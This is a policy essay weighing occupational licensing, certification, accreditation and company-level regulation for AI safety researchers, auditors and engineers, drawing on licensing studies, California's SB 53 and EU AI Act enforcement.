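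Studies of how licensing affects quality, including two that Kleiner and Soltas cite, have found different results in different occupations. Anderson, Brown and colleagues studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Barrios found that when states raised the education requirement for an accounting licence to 150 credit hours, fewer people entered the profession, including fewer strong candidates, and those who did enter had no better careers than accountants licensed under the old rules.

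The difference is probably because many midwives had little or no formal training before the laws, whereas the accountants already had degrees. AI safety researchers are more like the accountants, though some people who sell AI products may be more like the midwives, judging by the Covid-19 tools.

These figures apply only partly to AI safety. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence in every state. When they extrapolated to such occupations, licensing seemed to do more good than harm. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm other people, so the study leaves out the strongest reason for licensing AI workers.

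A voluntary certificate should reduce the number of workers much less than a licence, because people without the certificate can still work. Smith, Freeman and Caldwell (2018), in *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, suggest using such certificates more widely for this reason. The difference shrinks if large employers require the certificate, as the Pentagon did in cybersecurity.

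Research is also more international than dental assistance. *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, a research brief by Blair and Chung, cites a finding that state licences cut workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences had no such effect. Sharma's federal licence would avoid that problem inside the United States, but it could still discourage researchers from moving there or encourage companies to do the work abroad.

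If about 2,500 people work on AI safety, a fall of 17–29% would mean 425 to 725 fewer. Losing 725 people would cancel roughly a year of growth at the field's recent rate of 40%. Those lost would probably include some people who enter through fellowships without the usual degrees.

### What would the examination test?

Doubts that anyone could write a meaningful test helped end the American software engineering licence, and the British government postponed certifying AI auditors for similar reasons. Sharma replies that standards can start with crude minimum rules. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and everyone agrees that an engineer should not use data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. This is a good answer for ordinary AI products, where many failures come from basic mistakes with data.

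Certifying or licensing workers would do less to address the hazards that worry AI safety researchers. Researchers have no agreed method for showing that a model is not concealing its aims, so an examination would have to present today's tentative methods as correct. Sharma argued in 2023 that regulations should not prescribe how to do red teaming, because researchers may later find a better way to test models. The same argument applies to examinations. Clinical informatics took about ten years to replace its first outline, and AI methods change much faster. Sharma also concedes that American legislatures wrote some medical guidelines into statute, and that these went out of date while patients could not challenge them as substandard.

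A weak standard could make it harder for victims to win in court. Under customary care, an engineer who follows the profession's usual practice is normally safe from a malpractice claim, even if that practice is poor. Choi, in *AI Malpractice*, favours starting with strict liability, under which a defendant can be liable for harm without having been careless. Courts could later move to a malpractice standard for the parts of the work that still require expert judgement. Strict liability suits a field without a settled standard because it doesn't depend on one, but it doesn't help buyers identify competent engineers.

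Control of the standard is another problem. Sharma acknowledges that doctors have used their majority on medical licensing boards to limit entry, and suggests giving AI engineers no more than half the seats on their board. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules. This would help, but a few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so the engineers on the board would often own shares in the companies whose work they regulated. Sellers of courses and exams would also have reason to want a long syllabus.

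Enforcement costs money too. Sharma quotes a description of state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", so some bad doctors stay in practice. An AI board with the same problem would issue licences and rarely withdraw them. Buyers might then be worse off than with no licensing, because a hospital that trusts a licensed engineer may skip its own trial of a diagnostic tool, even though the licence shows only that the engineer once met an entry standard.

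### Researchers, auditors and engineers

A researcher's mistake usually does its damage slowly. If someone publishes a method for detecting deception that doesn't work, other researchers can find the fault before a company relies on it. The field most needs good new ideas from researchers, and the ability to produce them is very hard to test for. Even a coding test did little to predict how well MATS fellows would do. A licence for researchers would therefore exclude some people without reliably excluding those who would do poor work.

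It would make sense, however, to judge evaluators as auditors when their results decide whether a model is released, because there may be no time to check their work before the public starts using the model.

An auditor who misses a hazard gives a regulator or buyer false confidence, and the people harmed usually had no say in choosing the auditor. Auditing skill is also easier to test than research skill. Examiners could build a system with hidden faults, such as a cancer detector that fails on older women, and count how many of the faults each candidate finds.

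Such a test would need a lot of faults to be fair. Suppose it has ten, all equally hard to find, and the pass mark is seven. An auditor who finds 60% of faults on average would pass 38% of the time, and one who finds 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 50 faults and a pass mark of 35, those figures drop to about 10% and 3%. Fifty realistic faults would be expensive to build, and examiners would have to replace them once candidates began sharing the answers. Still, a client would learn far more from a practical examination like this than from 90 multiple-choice questions, though it would only cover kinds of fault that the examiners already knew about.

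Engineers can do the most immediate damage, because a fault in a widely used product reaches all its users at once. Parts of their work can be tested, including statistics, data handling and security. But large teams build AI systems, so it is often unclear whose decision caused a failure. Using AI agents to write code makes it even harder to assign responsibility to a particular engineer.

Sharma's comparison with the engineer's seal suggests a narrower rule, requiring a company to have one qualified person approve each high-risk release. The rest of the team would need no licence, so the field would lose few workers. England's clinical safety officers have a similar role, and the person approving an AI release would face the same pressure from their employer to sign. The approval would be more useful if the company had to report any attempt to overrule or replace that person, and if the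 law protected them from dismissal, as it does data protection officers in Europe.

### Other ways to check the work

AI safety employers already use work tests, which measure something close to the job and which they can change as soon as methods change. The main weakness of these tests is that each employer has to run its own and the results stay private, so they don't help a hospital or regulator choose an auditor.

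A public track record would help outsiders more than a certificate or licence. Before a release, an evaluator could publish an estimate of how often a model will fail in a given way, and anyone could later compare it with what happened. Customers seem to use this kind of information. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied an online market for home repairs and found that reviews and prices influenced customers' choices much more than verified licences did. But AI failures are harder to notice than bad home repairs, so companies would have to disclose incidents. Newcomers would also start with no record.

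Accrediting organisations suits assurance better than research, because teams usually carry out audits. An accreditor could repeat the planted-fault test every year with the staff the firm would send to a client. This would catch firms that win accreditation with their best people and then send juniors. Accreditation would also favour large firms that can afford the fees.

Governments can also put the duty on the company that builds the model and let it decide whom to hire. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make misleading statements about those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the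 state office receiving the reports has no clear power to make a company change what it does.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that US government agencies sort AI models by hazard level, much as the Department of Energy categorises nuclear hazards, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, similar to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. They could check a model and its safeguards directly, whereas licensing only assesses the people who made them. Unsettled knowledge would still be a problem, because the agencies would first have to agree on the hazard levels, but they could revise a safeguard without retraining and re-examining a whole profession.

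The EU has the broadest duties in force. Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained formal powers to investigate these companies, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

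The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They will have to judge evidence from companies that employ far more people who understand the models. Enforcing duties on firms therefore still depends on governments being able to hire good evaluators, and a practical test of auditing skill could help governments choose them.
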